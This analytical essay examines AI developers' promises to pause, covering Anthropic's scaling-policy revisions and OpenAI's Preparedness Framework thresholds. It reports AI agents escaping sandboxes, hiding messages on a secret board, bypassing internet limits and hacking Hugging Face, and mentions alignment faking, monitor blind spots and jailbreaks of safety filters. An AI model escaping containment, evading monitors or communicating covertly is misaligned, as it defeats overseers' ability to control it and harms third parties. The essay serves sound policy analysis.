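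Measurements of the best models were uncertain even within that limit. In March, METR (2026) examined how much errors in its estimates of task length might be inflating its measured time horizons. One approach suggested that the true horizons might be about 30 percent shorter, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent. If the true horizons were 60 percent shorter and ability doubled every four months, the trigger would be met more than five months too early.

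METR added much longer tasks in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the tests useful.

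The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If he is right, triggers based on METR's trend will stop companies earlier than necessary. But a model poor at messy office work could still be dangerous at a task with a clear measure of success, such as breaking into a computer.

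### Fast and slow takeoffs

The table assumes a constant doubling time, which may not last if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the trigger is set at one eighth of the dangerous level, the next doubling takes four months, and each one after that takes half as long as the last. The model reaches the dangerous level after 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months. A halt that takes 12 months would come five months too late.

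One of Karnofsky's tripwires is AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or that dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024. In a fast takeoff, which is a very rapid rise in AI ability, a company that builds such a model discovers the danger at about the same time as it becomes able to pull far ahead of its rivals. It may have only a few months to persuade anyone else of the danger.

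A slow takeoff leaves more time, but no single moment is clearly the time to stop. Each model is only a little more capable than the last, so its developer can plausibly claim that it adds little risk. The students with an uncertain threshold could have made the same claim about each chip they failed to buy. Setting an arbitrary line may therefore be better than waiting for an obvious one. A speed limit is somewhat arbitrary too, but drivers know what it is and the police can enforce it.

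Even a rapid change can cross a threshold without an obvious moment when it happens. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy had apparently been crossed already.

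It is hard to say when that happened. Anthropic's documents for two recent models put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and at about 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included unreleased models. In informal polls, some of Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, although METR considered this very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot easily judge because, according to Infobae, before the study was published Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

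### Changing the standard afterwards

A trigger may also fail because people keep changing their minds about what should count. Under one proposal, for "retroactive if-then commitments", developers would ask what they would have promised a few years ago and act as if they had promised it. In 2020, for example, they might have agreed to pause if a model seemed to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since shown such behaviour in tests. On this view, developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the developers have put them in place. A system that looks potentially dangerous would be reason enough to stop, even if it had not clearly met the old condition.

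Defenders of the companies' revisions reply that many early triggers were badly chosen. Someone writing in 2020 might have picked the ability to pass as human in a conversation, which chatbots have since gained without causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky said in 2024 that developers were making educated guesses about where to draw the lines, and that further analysis might undermine any of his own candidate triggers. He later wrote that people should judge a policy change on its merits, without presuming it is bad.

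Both arguments rely on hindsight. Nobody knows what developers would have signed in 2020, and anyone who writes the list today already knows which abilities have appeared. But a company that revises a trigger just as its model reaches it also knows how much it stands to gain from the change.

Recording the reason for each trigger would make these disputes easier to settle. Suppose a company had promised to pause once its models could answer expert questions about viruses, because it expected that such a model would let any novice make a virus. The trial by Hong and colleagues would be evidence against that reasoning, at least for the models of mid-2025, and the company could fairly propose a harder test. A company that had given no reason could call any trigger a mistake once it became inconvenient. Someone would still have to approve the change, and a company that can approve its own changes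 risks little by promising a strict trigger at the start.

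## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Until then, it had never found that a model met the conditions for a pause.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself.

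Each level required containment measures, mainly security against theft, before Anthropic trained a model at that level. It also required deployment measures before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improved methods. A test was supposed to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level, and Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the trigger at one test could therefore reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level before the next.

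If a test triggered and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. It could decide the test had been too cautious, but it would have to write new tests and revise the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

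Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI could help prevent the catastrophe.

But Anthropic could revise all of this. Its board had to approve any change, and nobody else could veto one. The board first had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before acting on it. The company expected most changes to be incremental.

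### The promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, and tests for its warning signs, before training a model past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered. It did not define ASL-4 that year because it expected any early definition to go out of date. Without a definition, a company with an ASL-3 model could keep scaling without knowing where it had to stop next.

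Anthropic was still working out which abilities would require ASL-4 safeguards when it issued the second version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It dropped the commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the company would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded to ASL-3 less than two months after dropping the commitment.

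People disagree about whether Anthropic kept its promise. It withdrew the commitment before activating ASL-3, so it did not break the policy then in force. Version 2.1 also clarified which abilities would need more than ASL-3 protection, and added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. However, anyone relying on the 2023 text would have seen Anthropic drop the commitment just before it was due, and GovAI, a research organisation, found that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

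They might also have missed the change. Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" in its public log of policy updates. It mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds there, but not the old commitment it replaced.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

Under the 2024 version, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This made the trigger more precautionary, but other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of testing could not yet support it, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It also admitted that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

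The precautionary rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that the risk was high.

Shortly beforehand, on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the company accepted it just as the old requirement was coming due.

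Karnofsky thinks the promise made Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks on these topics. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy required strong protection. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, staff also had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. They had to decide who deserved an exemption and get other companies that sold access to Claude to run the same filters.

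Many of the people involved had other priorities or doubted the danger. Karnofsky believes that without a public commitment, so many of them would have neglected the work that the protection would have been weak. The company also wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. When somebody later proposed relaxing a filter, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

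He is less sure that this was the best use of everyone's time, and he thinks the effect on security was mixed. The promise led Anthropic to build up its security team faster and to make large files of model weights harder to steal by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. But he worries that the company neglected routine improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

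Critics doubt that the filters are strong enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, estimated that someone could get past any model's protections with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project. His example involved a chemical weapon, but the strongest filters covered only biology. A member of the team that produced the example replied that they later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and that the flaw they reported was then fixed. Forty hours is still not much for a determined group, though anyone sending many suspicious requests risks being noticed.

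### Version 3.0

A model would cross a different threshold, "AI R&D-4", if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

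Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a single, higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. GovAI points out that the company also stopped promising the written case, although its new reports might contain some of the same analysis. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so the difficulty with Opus 4.6 cannot have been its original cause, though the timing looks bad.

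The bigger change was to the pause. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. It now argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore divided its old commitments into those it would carry out by itself, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights.

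Some promises to delay remained in an appendix. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
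| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can show strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected to be in the situation in the last row. None of these promises covers a model that is dangerous only because it can help someone make a biological weapon, which was the standard example of an if-then commitment. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards against that danger, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to maintain them.

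Anthropic also took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments.

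### Later versions and the research threshold

Four smaller revisions followed:

- Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
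- Version 3.4, in July, let Anthropic share the full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Two of these revisions also changed the threshold for automating research. Version 3.1 specified that AI's overall capabilities had to improve twice as fast, a stricter test than researchers becoming twice as productive. Under version 3.4, steady or slowing progress did not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to do so. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

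By October, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had apparently crossed this threshold, based on METR's estimate that the company's progress had nearly doubled. People at Anthropic had generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves if progress accelerated this dramatically. If Cotra was right, the old promise would have taken effect only about eight months after Anthropic withdrew it.

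### Why Karnofsky wanted to drop the pause

Karnofsky's first reason was that Anthropic could not have met the higher requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from well-resourced states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cited a judgment by RAND, a think tank, that no one could currently achieve RAND's highest level of security.

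Karnofsky writes that he already thought such security was out of reach if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he wanted developers to agree that it was desirable and start working toward it. He also assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't do. Anthropic had said in 2024 that the safeguards it listed were achievable with enough investment and planning. Most of that list concerned ASL-3, but the company already expected to need protection against states once models could automate AI research.

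His second reason was the effect on Anthropic's judgement. If staff found that a model had crossed a higher threshold, the company would have to slow down or stop. That would badly hurt the company and, in his view, bring little benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold or that the safeguards were nearly good enough.

This could distort an assessment even if everyone was honest. Suppose ten tests of a model give mixed results. A team that knows that finding the model had reached a threshold would halt the company will probably check the alarming results more carefully than the reassuring ones, and find more reasons to discount them. GovAI also accepts that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

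Removing the pause makes it easier to report danger honestly, but a report of danger no longer obliges the company to stop. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky thought outside review was still too experimental to commit to widely. Few organisations had the expertise, many potential reviewers had friends at Anthropic or hoped for donations from its staff, and the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable review. The policy now requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

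His third reason was that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably persuade no one. In the grey zone, he expected people to see it as a false alarm. Other developers would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He added that a proposal to slow down is more credible from a company that is ahead.

Karnofsky also argues more generally that a promise is useful only if its author can predict what the right thing to do will be. A bad promise can take safety staff away from more valuable work, or lead people to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about those circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule.

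He wanted the change made early because the old goals were already distorting daily work, and because dropping them at the last possible moment would do more to encourage a race. He thought that moment might come fairly soon.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the October 2024 version much better than the original. From then on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to press the US government to act. In 2023 the only exception of this kind was for an extreme emergency, which would not have included an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards.

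Anthropic's public statements also described a stronger commitment than Karnofsky's later account did. The company told the British government that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally", and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of them. In 2024 it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opens with the same description.

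Employees apparently made stronger claims in private. Habryka says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic as Odysseus was bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. One of his examples is a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger insisted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been describing the policy as it then stood, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website operator who promises users never to share their private messages, then rewrites the privacy policy and shares them.

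Both men have a point. The 2023 text said when Anthropic would pause and how the company could change the text. As far as the published documents show, Anthropic followed that procedure. But somebody who asks whether a company will stop wants to know what it will do under pressure, and "unless we decide otherwise" would have been an important part of the answer. Karnofsky himself accepts that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

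### What the critics thought was lost

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise. He did not want it to pause just because it had said it would. But he argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who believed the promise. Some had relied on Anthropic's promises when choosing where to work or whether to support the company. He thought the reversal would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements. He wanted Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things, not that it is "committed" to them.

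Habryka thinks some people also made poor strategic decisions because they relied on Anthropic's commitment. When he warned that China would steal any powerful American model, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Another participant in the discussion, who knew people working on AI security, had never heard them cite Anthropic's policy as a reason for their plans.

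Mowshowitz also objected to Karnofsky's complaint that people treated revisions as dishonourable. He argued that public anger was the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so a promise would restrain a company very little if people judged every revision only on its merits, as Karnofsky wished. That seems right about promises to pause, which are meant to hold when the company has found good reasons to continue. Karnofsky did want revisions to be somewhat difficult, and pointed out that his own had taken about a year.

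Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One reader searched for a published prediction that it was empty and found none, though Habryka recalled Yudkowsky saying such things to Anthropic staff at a conference in 2024. "Empty" fits the promise to pause better than the policy as a whole, which did lead Anthropic to build filters that annoyed its customers.

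GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a well-known promise. A pause might also have alarmed governments in a way that a Risk Report would not. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might cite Anthropic's retreat as a reason to weaken their own without publishing anything in return.

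Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and they valued the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that, whatever its competitors did, Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval to release very capable models.

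### Why one promise changed conduct and the other did not

Anthropic kept its promise of ASL-3 safeguards largely because it could do so while continuing to train and sell models. The work was expensive and irritating, but finite. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The pause was instead meant for cases where the safeguards could not be achieved in time, and when Anthropic faced such a case, it decided the promise was unreasonable.

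Karnofsky presents the change mainly as learning from experience, and some of it was. Anthropic discovered how ambiguous its tests could be and how little alarm they caused. But he had doubted from the start that anyone could quickly secure a model against states, and people outside Anthropic had told its staff the same. By 2026 the threshold was much closer, so keeping the promise would have meant giving up far more. This looks a good deal like time inconsistency, even though Anthropic made the change before the trigger was reached.

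The prospect of a pause may also have helped get the ASL-3 safeguards built. A team is likely to get more help from colleagues if missing a deadline could stop the company's next model. Karnofsky accepts that the prospect of a pause was a stronger incentive than embarrassment, but he thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

The Roadmap will test his view. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, by starting some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were fairly easy to meet. Anthropic has not yet shown that the research projects can produce the kind of security it once promised to have before going further.

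## What OpenAI and other developers did when thresholds were reached

OpenAI still had a written promise to halt development after Anthropic withdrew its own, and in August 2026 one of OpenAI's models came close enough to the trigger to test that promise. The promise is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. The framework sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

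OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High in capability. For one rated Critical, it must also have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of the company's leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Two precautionary ratings

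OpenAI first used the High safeguards for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. A model meets the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High.

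The framework required stronger security and protection against misuse for a model that reached the High threshold. OpenAI had started preparing both by June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so it could release the model with these safeguards without pausing. Since nobody had shown that the model reached the High threshold, OpenAI did slightly more than the framework required.

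In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyberattack capability. This rating requires security controls, protection against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model misbehaving before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. As before, OpenAI released the model without pausing. Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and possibly California's new AI safety law (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied the accusation.

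The wording is open to dispute. The list of requirements includes the safeguards against misbehaviour unconditionally, but the explanation beside it describes a danger that arises when cyber ability is combined with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A company could argue that it needs those safeguards only for a model with both abilities. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* added the word "probably" when summarising the requirement.

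The danger described in that explanation was that a model might get past sandboxing, the isolation meant to contain it during tests, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's agents got past their sandboxing that summer.

### Astra and the promise to halt

Under the framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

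On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It announced the finding the next day, along with stricter isolation, limited network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

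OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but OpenAI did not halt Astra's development. On 18 August, it wrote that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused, while others met the new rules and had continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework required this.

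| What the April 2025 text provided for a Critical model | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest |
| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently reduce the risk | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring from August |
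| OpenAI "expect[s]" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged on 1 September that it had them |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what starts the halt and what ends it. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but it requires a halt only once a model has reached Critical. In August, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, so it could argue that it had to add the safeguards but did not yet have to halt.

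The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which it could do by writing them down. So it could say that its new security rules ended the halt as soon as it adopted them, though its August posts did not call those rules a Critical standard. *Path to Astra*, its 1 September post, comes closer. It says that safeguards for such a model must robustly stop malicious users and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. These are goals, and a company and its critics can disagree about whether it has met them.

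On a generous reading, OpenAI followed the wording of its framework by pausing only the work that failed a security check. But someone who had read in 2025 that a Critical model meant a halt would have expected much more than that.

OpenAI had also put off deciding what it would do about a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting those rules now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore decided what to require for a Critical model when it had or nearly had one, and knew how much each requirement would delay it.

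By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and separately took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

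To avoid the Critical label, OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It instead applied the label to Astra, a model it was about to sell, which counts in its favour. But it announced the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the label did not delay the product any further.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses other filters as a backup to those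 refusals, and expected them to block some legitimate work at first.

### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI's largest pauses that summer followed incidents that its thresholds did not cover.

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most ran on an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards, and many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned an internal service for installing software into a secret message board, reached the internet through it, and began looking elsewhere for answers to the tasks. On 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's computers, and over the following days they obtained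 passwords and some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day investigators connected the agents to the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four other services.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the system that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued under tighter controls.

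The framework did not commit OpenAI to this pause, because its thresholds concern what a model can do, and OpenAI had no rule for stopping after an accident. OpenAI later presented the pause as fulfilling a broader commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. That commitment covers almost any danger, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

A more specific trigger could have stopped the agents earlier. One of them left its first message for the others on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the board, and the tests resumed. If OpenAI had promised to stop as soon as an agent reached the internet from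 a sealed environment, it would have had to pause about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would have worked only if the people who saw the breach had told someone with the power to stop the tests.

OpenAI paused again after an incident on 20 September. An agent training to find information online was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found that the system for looking up internet addresses was still connected and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and decided never to resume training that model. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and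 had tested its defences further.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the pause to a gap in its network controls. The company told Condon's news agency, the Associated Press, that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

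The September incident also tested a small if-then rule inside the company. In August OpenAI had described a new procedure under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false. In September the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline within five weeks of publishing it. Staff did not know what the rule required, and nobody seems to have been tempted to continue. Game theorists usually study promises that fail for other reasons.

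Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's count of 11 days includes the days between the incident and the public announcement. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from an OpenAI statement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

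In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This decision was separate from the pause in training. The model reportedly did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions, which is a problem with its behaviour, while the framework's thresholds concern capabilities. But if the new model was as capable as Astra, OpenAI could not have released it under the framework without sufficient safeguards against misbehaviour, so the decision may have been close to what was required.

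### What other developers promised and reported

Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert below each dangerous capability level, so that the company can prepare before a model gets there. In 2025 DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for cyberattacks, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. That summer a version called Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework required a response plan, which could include putting deployment or development on hold but did not have to. DeepMind released both models and did not announce a pause. This was consistent with its commitments, which required little that would slow it down.

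Most companies have left themselves similar freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. No developer scored more than 50 percent for its policy on pausing development. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a typical company could have improved a good deal without new science.

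Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. xAI, for example, promised that it "may" shut down a system. The researchers also found it unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

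Meta's 2025 framework was worded more firmly than xAI's, requiring Meta to stop development at the highest risk level. But a model reached that level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, the promise to stop might not apply. The SaferAI study warns that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. OpenAI's provision for adjusting its safeguards when a rival lacks them raises the same concern.

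These grades measure documents, and companies may behave better or worse than their documents require. In 2026, OpenAI stopped a great deal of work after two incidents for which it had promised nothing specific. When Astra approached the only threshold that called for a halt, OpenAI stopped less work than its document suggested it would.

### Short pauses and problems without a quick repair

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that companies will stop when the danger is concrete. OpenAI stopped within a day of learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face, though no law required it to. The company described great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored, and this expense continued after the pauses ended. Altman wrote in August that "we always said we would take action" if abilities were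 outrunning safety work (quoted in Axios).

Sceptics see a company that stops briefly, on its own terms, and then resumes. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight, according to the technology site tbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", but thought the details and follow-through would matter.

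The pauses were short, but a conditional pause is supposed to end when the safeguards exist. If OpenAI could repair its network in 11 days, it had no reason to wait longer. Its September conditions were fairly clear, and the tests it ran before resuming found real weaknesses. The lack of an outside check is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

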